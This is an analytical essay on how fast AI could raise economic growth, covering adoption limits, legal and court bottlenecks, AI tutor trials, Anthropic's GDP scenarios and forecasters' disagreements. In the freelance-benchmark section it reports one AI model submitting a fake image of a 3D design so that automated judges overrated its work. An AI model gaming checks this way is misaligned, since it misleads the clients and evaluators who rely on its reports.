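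Data centres help fund their suppliers' expansion, as the growing turbine orders show. But until the new capacity is ready, data centres compete with other buyers, and they can usually pay more. By the figures in *Part 1*, the building, cooling, power equipment and networking make up about 35% of a data centre's cost, and the servers make up the rest. If everything except the servers became 50% more expensive, the data centre would cost about 18% more. The same increase in construction prices would add 30% to the total cost for a housing developer who spends 60% of the budget on construction. The data centre's owner also loses more from waiting, because expensive chips become outdated while they sit idle.

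Binder expects this competition to become much stronger once robots work well, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first. Housing would be affected most where it needs the same things as data centres, such as electricians, transformers and grid capacity, and less where it needs carpenters or city land, which data centres hardly use. A boom could delay new homes even in places with no data centres under construction, because electrical equipment sells on a national or world market.

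But fast growth doesn't require sacrificing housing for long. In *Part 2*, reinvesting 30% of output instead of half, and leaving the rest for homes and other consumption, delays the first doubling of the power supply by about a year, to 5.3 years. A scenario in which housing stands still for a decade while robots build factories everywhere needs a reason why nobody accepts that delay, or a limit on homebuilding other than the supply of workers and materials.

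## Offices, schools, courts and care, where law, adoption and demand set the speed

A developer with plenty of robots and materials still can't build homes without planning permission. Similar limits, which have little to do with what machines can do, explain much of the slowness in office work, schools, courts and care. The law may require a person or a procedure, organisations may take years to adopt a technology, or buyers may want a human.

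Each reason has its own sign and would end in a different way.

| Reason | How to recognise it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Some organisations already do the task with AI, legally and to their customers' satisfaction, while similar ones don't | Time, easier products or competition |
| Law | A provider and a buyer both want the deal, but it is illegal or has to wait for an official | A change in the rule |
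| Demand for people | Buyers pay more for a human even though a machine may legally do the task and does it equally well | A change in taste |

Law, adoption and demand limit growth only once AI can do the task, and several of these limits can apply at once. If a legislature allowed AI judges tomorrow, courts would still need years to buy and test the systems, and some defendants would insist on a human judge.

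### Why adoption takes time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that adoption has its own limits on how fast it can happen. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give millions of people access to a new model in a day, but people then have to change their habits, organisations and laws before the model makes much difference, and a better model doesn't remove those barriers. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large but gradual effects.

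Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, divides the path into four stages, each with its own limits:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. They tend to crowd around popular ideas.
2. Companies turn the method into products. A model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell for serious uses.
3. Individuals learn to use the products.
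4. Organisations, laws and norms change to suit them.

His historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the machines where they were. The bigger gains came decades later, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

Many people can have access to AI but use it for little of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. If that figure held, using AI in half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5%. A sector's growth could speed up considerably while use was spreading, but the boost would then end unless AI also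 became more helpful per hour.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't holding it back, because earlier computers had already improved them. The remaining bottlenecks are often legal or organisational. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

Radiology is harder to classify. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified a skill that explains this. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But where the law requires a doctor to sign every report, that requirement is a simpler explanation.

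### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, according to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train staff before it can use software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without any of that. The essay cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

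Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% and 12% figures probably differ because the surveys asked different people and defined use differently. Neither figure measures whether doctors treated more patients or gave better care.

The argument about aggressive adopters works best where fast adopters can take customers from slow ones. If one accounting firm halves its bookkeeping prices, its rivals have to copy it or lose business. Courts have no rivals, and many state schools admit pupils by address. Construction firms do compete, but Goolsbee and Syverson found that the more productive ones hadn't gained a larger share of the work.

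The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly. The project expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape elsewhere later. AI research could therefore take off in the scenario while schools and courts still worked as before.

In late 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will spread gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do, as well as they do but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if strong AGI came into use within the next decade, the result wouldn't be normal. The AI 2027 camp's median dates for building it ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would first have to learn from years of real-world use, and they expect people to outperform the best AI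 in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both camps expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious, because AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This mistake was about capability, so it doesn't refute what they said about adoption. An author can still have offices change slowly before strong AGI without contradicting either camp. After strong AGI, slow adoption is a weak reason for delay, because AI that learns a new job as well as the best people could do much of the work of bringing itself into the workplace.

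### Freelance projects and the cost of checking

AI has improved very quickly at office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from real freelance projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

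The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in results that Anthropic published in November 2026. Better models explain only part of the rise. In July, a second AI checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, and the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

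A client still has to check whether a piece of work is acceptable, and AI isn't yet good at this. 新智元 reports that automated judges overrated one model almost threefold. That model had also submitted a fake image of a 3D design, which the judges could only have caught by opening the design.

Suppose a person needs two hours to check the AI's attempt and, if it fails, does the whole project in 11.5 hours.

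| Projects the AI completes | Human hours per project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 11.5 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| 16.1% | 11.6 | 1 |
| 41.3% | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2 | 5.8 |

In this example, trying AI first wasted time in 2025, broke even in July 2026 and saved about a quarter of the work by November. A firm that ignored AI agents until this summer may have correctly judged that they weren't worth using. Adoption can look stuck for a long time and then rise quickly, even if managers stay just as cautious. The last row also shows the most work that AI can save unless checking gets faster.

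SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of almost 50,000 freelancers on Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The data end in March 2026, before the best agents could complete a fifth of such projects, so the drop isn't evidence of how clients respond to today's agents. It may come mostly from clients who did small jobs themselves with a chatbot.

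New work is also appearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Total spending on freelancers might therefore not fall, even if AI takes over many of their current tasks.

Work inside an organisation seems harder for AI than a self-contained project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what colleagues want and which document is out of date. Offices will probably change quickly where they can assign work as self-contained projects, and more slowly elsewhere.

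### Licences, liability and purchasing

Some legal limits on AI change as the technology improves, but licensing rules don't. In the United States, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a person's particular situation. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the effect on people sued by their creditors. More than 70% lose because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with New York's response form and asked the courts to protect them from the licensing rule. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision. AI could explain the form for almost nothing, but it is unclear whether that would be legal.

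Some legal work could become cheaper without changes to the rules. A 2017 survey found that lawyers, many of them in small firms, spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could charge for. They spent the rest finding clients, doing administration and collecting payments. AI can help with all of these.

Liability, unlike licensing, becomes a smaller barrier to adoption as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose AI saves a clinic $50 per patient but leads to one extra $1 million claim for every 10,000 patients. The claims cost $100 per patient, so the clinic is better off without the AI. If the AI improves until it causes one extra claim per 50,000 patients, that cost falls to $20 and the clinic gains by using it. Liability could eventually speed up adoption if courts began to treat doctors who ignored a reliable AI as negligent.

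Purchasing rules slow AI adoption by institutions more than by the people who work in them. A teacher can use a chatbot to plan a lesson, but the school needs a contract before it can connect AI to pupils' records. These rules therefore matter most where AI has to work with an institution's own files or equipment.

### Courts and planning offices

In a lawsuit, each side wants better arguments than the other. If both get the same AI, they may produce far more documents without settling the dispute any sooner. Curl and colleagues compare this with the arrival of digital documents, which made searching easier but also gave lawyers much more to demand from their opponents. This exchange of evidence accounts for a third to a half of the cost of cases that involve it, so making it free would cut the total by that much if neither side asked for more evidence. But if the cost per document fell by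 90% and the number of documents rose tenfold, the exchange would cost the same as before.

Business contracts have also grown longer. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. Some of the extra pages may deal with real risks, but someone still has to understand those pages before signing.

Judges then become the bottleneck. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year and decides all of them, and then filings double. After three years, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits three years. If AI also helps the judges decide 50% more cases a year, the backlog after three years is 1,500 cases and the wait is one year.

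Courts could hire more judges, but this takes money and political agreement. Arbel calculates that giving the federal courts all the money spent on civil legal aid would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Courts can also lower their standards, and some that couldn't keep up with debt cases already leave them to assistants. A forecast based only on the number of decided cases would count these lower standards as progress.

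Curl and colleagues want people to keep a role in judging, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. They think the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts. AI judges in those courts would therefore require a constitutional amendment or a surprising court decision, but AI clerks wouldn't.

Planning permission also involves both a procedure and people on opposing sides. Suppose a block of flats needs two years for permission and 18 months for construction. If robots cut construction to three months, the whole project takes 27 months instead of 42, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. AI could write the application in a day, but it could help neighbours write their objections just as quickly. Many planning rules also limit how much anyone may build on a plot, and working faster doesn't change those limits.

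### Whether the rules would last

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine objections to explosive growth. One is regulation, which they judge unlikely to prevent such growth. AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, so governments would have strong reasons to allow it and businesses would have strong reasons to get around a ban. Governments would also worry about falling behind militarily, and enforcement would get harder as training became cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear energy and more like nuclear arms control, which didn't stop the weapons from spreading.

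Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left anyway. It repealed the bans in the 1840s, after industry had spread.

Rules about legal services have lasted much better. LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unauthorised legal practice in several states since 2011 and has had to change its business as a result. Utah and Arizona recently relaxed their rules to let non-lawyers own and invest in law firms. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints, but lawyers and business groups asked the supreme courts of both states to limit the reforms. Utah's court tightened its requirements, and the number of authorised providers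 fell from 39 to 11 between 2022 and 2025. Arizona's court left the reforms alone, and the number there rose from 19 to 136. Both states had access to the same technology, so law was probably the binding constraint.

England couldn't watch every ship, and smuggled machines worked just as well abroad. Smuggling can't get around the law on court judgments, because a judgment is worthless unless the state enforces it. Incumbents can also use the law to resist competitors. Uber and Airbnb broke local rules, paid the fines and grew so popular that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise them. Their customers could see at once that they were getting a good deal. Legal advice is hard to judge even afterwards, which makes it easier for lawyers to argue that the public needs protection from cheaper competitors.

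Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is convincing when applied to a worldwide ban that would have to last decades. It is much weaker when applied to one profession's rules in one country, because those rules deprive the public of far less than a ban on AI would. That loss would grow, though, if nearly everything else became cheap and a divorce still cost a month's pay.

### Laws for the fastest sector

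Law could also slow AI research itself. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law, but all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

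Requiring approval before release delays AI's use in places like offices and hospitals, but a company may be able to keep using the unreleased model for its own research. The feedback loop in AI research could then continue. A limit on the growth of capabilities would constrain that loop directly. It might also be easier to enforce than a ban on lawyers using chatbots, because large training runs need so much hardware that they are hard to hide.

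Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and anything that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold in that time.

### When the person is part of the product

Erdil and Besiroglu use chess to explain why some work might stay human even if machines could do it better. Computers have played better than any human for years, but the best human players still earn a living from tournaments. People may also prefer human therapists and teachers.

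Earlier substitutes for live services suggest when this preference is strong enough to matter. When films gained soundtracks in the late 1920s, cinemas soon dismissed most of their musicians, because audiences came to see the film. Airline websites took over much of travel agents' work because most customers only wanted a ticket. Concerts survived because people go to see the performers, but as a smaller and more expensive product than recordings, which account for most of the music people hear today.

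A job can include both kinds of work. A care worker changes sheets, hands out medicine, keeps records and spends time with residents. Many residents may not mind a machine changing the sheets, and some may prefer one to help them wash, but they may still want a person to talk to. If conversation takes a quarter of the staff's time and machines take over everything else, the same staff can provide four times as much conversation. That would be a large improvement, but any further increase would require more carers.

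Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. With σ at one third, output could still grow 32-fold if people insisted on humans for 10% of tasks, and eightfold if they insisted on humans for 25%. Both figures assume that everyone who loses other work moves into the human-only tasks and does them equally well. If nobody moved, by the same formula, output would grow only about threefold and twofold, respectively. At 30% growth a year, a 32-fold rise takes 13 years and a threefold rise takes just over four. A preference for human workers is therefore a poor reason to rule out explosive growth, but it could end such growth fairly soon.

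It is also a poor reason to expect most offices to stay slow. In the Upwork data, freelancers' profiles, education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the most exposed fields after ChatGPT appeared, while the hourly rate became more useful. SmarterArticles reports a shift towards the cheaper end of the market, so clients there seem to care less about who does the work.

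Letting people choose between AI and a human judge would test demand for human judges better than asking for their opinions. Curl and colleagues suggest offering AI arbitration alongside ordinary courts. Someone facing a small debt claim might prefer a quick AI decision to waiting years, while someone with more to lose might insist on a judge. If most people chose the AI even in serious cases, demand would no longer be a good reason to expect courts to keep human judges.

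### Three trials of AI tutors

AI can already explain mathematics cheaply at any hour. Three randomised trials from 2026 tested whether students learn more with an AI tutor. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* studied eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's tutor. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same university courses with and without access to a tutor, across 30 instructors.

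The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. The last column shows where a student from the exact middle of the class would rank if everyone else's scores stayed the same.

| Trial | Use of the tutor | Effect | New position, from the lowest (0) to the highest (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Led by teachers | Maths scores up by 0.26 | 60 |
| Tennessee | Students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor | – |
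| US university | Students had access as part of the course | Final grades down by 0.37 | 36 |

The Tennessee trial is the clearest example of slow adoption. Most students rarely used the tutor, even though their schools had it and no law stopped them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well the tutor teaches, but it shows that making one available isn't enough to get most students to use it regularly.

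The university result is more worrying, because better AI might make it worse. Students may have let the tutor do the thinking and then struggled in exams. If so, a more capable tutor could do more of the work for them and leave them knowing even less. Teachers can reduce that risk by deciding when students use the tutor and what they have to do without it, which may partly explain the good result in Sierra Leone. But the trials also differed in country, age group and subject, so they can't prove that the teachers made the difference.

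In Sierra Leone, the gain over the eight-week trial was equivalent to more than a year of typical progress there. This would amount to a pace multiplier of six or more only if pupils kept gaining at that rate, and nobody has shown that the next eight weeks would bring another year's progress. In countries where pupils usually learn more in a year, the same gain would represent less time. Stronger students also gained the most, so some pupils may have improved very little even though the average gain was large.

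Schools could improve much faster than they do now if they learned how to use these tutors well, but they would still have trouble following AI's growth curve. A school that tries a new method each term and waits for the results gets about three rounds of improvement a year, however fast the software changes. Pupils also have to do the learning themselves, at the speed of a human brain. Even if they finished a year's mathematics in eight weeks, most working parents would still need a safe place for them to spend the rest of the year.

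## Adding the sectors up to a forecast for the whole economy

If schools and courts barely speed up, the effect on GDP depends on how much of total spending goes to them, and that share rises as other things get cheaper. A table of sectors therefore implies a growth path for the whole economy, which may not match the scenario's stated growth rate.

### From sector growth to GDP

It helps to forecast the level of income first. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from the answer. Becoming twice as rich would take average growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6%, and at that rate people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Growth also takes time to build up. If it started at 2% and rose steadily, it would have to reach about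 7.5% in year 15 for incomes to double over that period.

To get a GDP path from sectors, multiply each sector's growth by its share of spending, add the results, then update the shares and repeat. The updating is where contradictions appear. Suppose GDP grows by 15% a year in a scenario where schools, courts, care, housing and other slow sectors start with half of all spending and grow by only 1%. A simple average suggests that the fast half has to grow by 29% a year. But its prices fall as its output rises, so its share shrinks. With σ at 0.5, the weak-link formula gives higher rates:

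| Year | Growth needed in the fast half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 326% |
| 6 | No rate is enough |

The slow half limits the economy to a little over twice its original size, but the forecast has GDP passing that limit in year 6. The author could resolve this contradiction by forecasting an earlier end to the boom, assuming faster growth in the slow sectors, or arguing for a higher σ. If σ were 1, growth of 31% a year in the fast half would be enough to sustain the forecast GDP growth indefinitely.

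### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns assumptions about AI into a path for American GDP up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, has an interest in people expecting large effects because its parent company sells AI. But the paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and 18 economists, including Moll, commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers considered the most extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the most modest one understated what the data already show.

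The model divides workers into two groups and follows wages and jobs in both, but AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. The calculation has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to help with or take over some share of all the tasks people do.
2. People use AI for only some of the occasions when those tasks come up.
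3. Each use makes the work more productive by a certain amount.
4. Multiplying these three numbers by workers' share of income, 60%, gives the approximate rise in the whole economy's productivity.

In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57% gain. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms add machines to do the automated tasks, while many displaced workers find other jobs.

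| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Uses in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.5% | 16.6% |
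| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all tasks, which is 48% of today's cognitive tasks. The paper gives the growth rate in this scenario as 15.4% compounded continuously, which equals 16.6% compounded once a year. At that rate, a country would become ten times as rich in 15 years.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI does about 1.4% of tasks. That share doubles every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 13 or 14 months in the substantial one, and every nine or ten months in the one that reaches 30%. On the paper's curves, AI would be doing about 2% of tasks by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the fastest. Most of the difference in GDP appears only after 2027, so the scenarios can be told apart earlier by the share of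 tasks AI does. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, use and productivity are rising.

Growth accelerates sharply in the extreme scenario because the paper assumes S-shaped curves for capability and use, not because of a feedback loop. If those curves continue past 2030, AI takes over another 13% of all tasks during 2029, 12% during 2030, 9% during 2031 and 5% during 2032. The additions shrink because AI is running out of cognitive work to take over. Growth would then slow unless robots took over physical work or research sped up a great deal. By contrast, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models an economy with a long list of necessary tasks of all kinds, where a steady fall in the cost of automation is enough to keep the growth rate rising. Whether the extreme scenario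 leads to superexponential growth or a one-time jump therefore depends on the automation of physical work, which the model behind that scenario leaves out.

### Why Jones is an author of both fast and slow forecasts

Charles Jones also wrote a paper with Tonetti in which growth accelerates only slowly. The two papers differ mainly in how fast machines take over human tasks in their models.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Extreme scenario |
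|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% in private business, 4% in computers | About 8%, rising to 14% in 2029 |
| Where that rate comes from | History since 1950 | Assumption |
| σ | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Research leads to more automation | Yes | No, the gains from AI are set in advance |
| Period | Several decades | To 2030 |

The higher σ matters far less than the automation rate. If we assume full employment and unlimited capital for simplicity, the paper's equations give a GDP gain of 58% in the extreme scenario, and lowering σ to 0.2 reduces the gain to 46%. Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb for long-run growth gives 2.6% a year at the historical automation rate and a σ of 0.2, but about 11% if machines take over 8% of the remaining tasks each year. The slow forecast and the fast scenario are therefore compatible, because they assume different rates of automation.

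In his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones also treats both rapid acceleration and business as usual as possible, and expects the future to lie between them. He writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Jones has been an Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. According to the author's note, the company approached him after he had finished the essay, so the job doesn't explain its conclusions.

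### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They see 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

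The extreme scenario only partly meets the first condition. Automation is fast but not economy-wide, because the model rules out rapid progress in robotics. The scenario still produces double-digit growth in 2029, so automating cognitive work alone may be enough to sustain such growth for a year or so, though not for a decade.

The second condition holds until 2030 because new tasks keep moving to machines, which raises capital's share of income from 40% to 55%. But the model has only two groups of occupations, and it places teachers, lawyers and nurses in the cognitive one. In the model, AI can take over their tasks just as it takes over bookkeeping, with no separate limits for licensing, judges or people who want a human. If such limits protected a fifth of cognitive work, AI would have to do 60% of the rest to reach the same total. The model also has no separate limit for energy or other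 scarce physical inputs.

The scenario looks least consistent on investment, which is part of the third condition. By 2030, its capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Based on the paper's ratio of capital to output, the stock has to grow from about $110 trillion in mid-2026 to about $183 trillion at the start of 2030. Americans and foreign investors would have to invest about $28 trillion a year, including the replacement of worn-out equipment. That is roughly three quarters of American GDP, compared with about a fifth now.

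Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of ordinary saving would provide. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which world markets finance and builders can install within a year or two. This argument is reasonable for today's data centres but hard to believe at $28 trillion a year. When they assume that capital responds less to higher returns, the GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. Anyone forecasting the full 32% has to explain who would supply the money and build the power stations.

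EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on another model that is just as sensitive to investment. In this model, by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation.

The other half of the third condition is having someone to buy the output. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. The consumer market would shrink, so AI innovation could lose the returns it needs. For example, if GDP grew by 40% but consumers' share of it fell from 80% to 40%, they would buy 30% less than before. A company that sells AI tutors to families would then have fewer sales even though GDP had grown.

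Sales to other businesses could make up for this for a while, since a robot factory also buys AI. But investors ultimately build factories because they expect people to want the products. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income. These transfers would also support consumer demand, although the model leaves out how weak demand affects output. The bottleneck seems avoidable, but only if owners spend much more or governments redistribute on a scale that Korinek and colleagues note has no precedent for technological change.

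For the fourth condition, the scenario leaves out catastrophic risks and financial crises. An attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would cut growth from 16.6% to about 11%, so a single incident would have to be very large to prevent double-digit growth by itself. An incident could do more damage by frightening investors. Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that incidents involving advanced models could reduce confidence, and that losses could spread through heavily indebted AI companies.

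The scenario doesn't meet the fifth condition at all. By 2030 the economy's stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research budgets grow only in line with GDP. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the paper includes the effects of that self-improvement directly in the gains it assumes for each task. So growth can exceed 10% for one year without explosive progress in all research, as long as AI itself improves quickly enough. Moll and Imas's fifth condition is more plausible as a requirement for sustained growth.

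A list of conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. But the actual conditions aren't independent, since AI that could do most office work would also attract investment and help with research.

### A bet on 15%

Moll has bet money on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person rises to 15% above its previous peak within a year. Otherwise, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will pay $60,000. The bet measures growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

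At the bet's odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance of happening, so it can accept the bet while still thinking such growth is unlikely. The two sides may therefore disagree less than the stakes suggest. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine.

Under the extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win the bet, with growth of 16.6%, or about 16.3% per person. They would lose easily under the substantial scenario. They would also lose if the economy grew 12% a year for six years, even though incomes would nearly double. If Moll wins, that will be good evidence against the fastest scenarios but weak evidence that AI changed little.

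### How far apart the forecasts are

Moll and Imas collect several forecasts from AI insiders. Amodei expects AI could push economic growth to 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks growth could reach 30% or more this decade. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s.

Most economists expect far less growth. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects average American growth of 3 to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter instead choose their model's settings to fit industry forecasts and stock prices, and get expected long-term growth of about 7%, with a great deal of risk.

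| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon | 3 to 4% | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Wachter and Wachter | 7% | 2.8 times |
| Amodei | 10 to 15% | 4 to 8 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |
| Douglas | 100% | 33,000 times |

The last column shows how different the claims are by extending each rate over 15 years, though the people making them may not expect the rates to last that long. A 100% rate is believable only for a short period.

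Prominent insiders may not be typical of people who work on AI. In a survey from early 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public each gave a median forecast of about 2.5% growth a year. But the public's more detailed expectations imply faster growth. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. Putting each person's answers into the model gives a median growth rate of just over 5% in 2030. People seem not to have worked out what the AI they expect would do to GDP, or else they doubt that GDP would respond as it does in the model.

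The model's inputs can also show where disagreements come from. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the productivity gain rises about 20-fold:

- Coverage accounts for a factor of 2.5, since AI can affect 50% of tasks instead of 20%.
- Adoption accounts for a factor of 3.
- The gain per use accounts for a factor of about 2.7.

On a logarithmic scale, coverage therefore explains about 30% of the gap, and the other two factors explain the rest. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes a similar case, in which Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got very different forecasts from the same formula because they used different inputs.

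Disagreements about higher growth rates depend more on which sectors are included. Raising growth from about 5% to 17% takes only faster and deeper automation of the same cognitive work, but reaching 100% requires robots that can build factories and power stations, as in Binder's calculation. Data from offices over the next few years could therefore settle much of the dispute between Moll and Amodei, but Douglas's forecast depends on physical work that those data don't cover.

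More data may not bring technologists and economists into agreement, though. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that they remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that this is because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy. This is plausible, since software is one of the fastest-moving sectors, but economists could make the opposite mistake by extrapolating from 150 years of steady growth.

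### What GDP misses

AI's effect on GDP is still small. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America puts it at 0.1%, though the bank expects the eventual productivity boom to be as much as ten times larger. It is hard to tell from such figures how much any one sector has changed. For example, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist, and nobody could tell from that rate alone that electric light, antibiotics, aircraft or the internet had arrived in that time.

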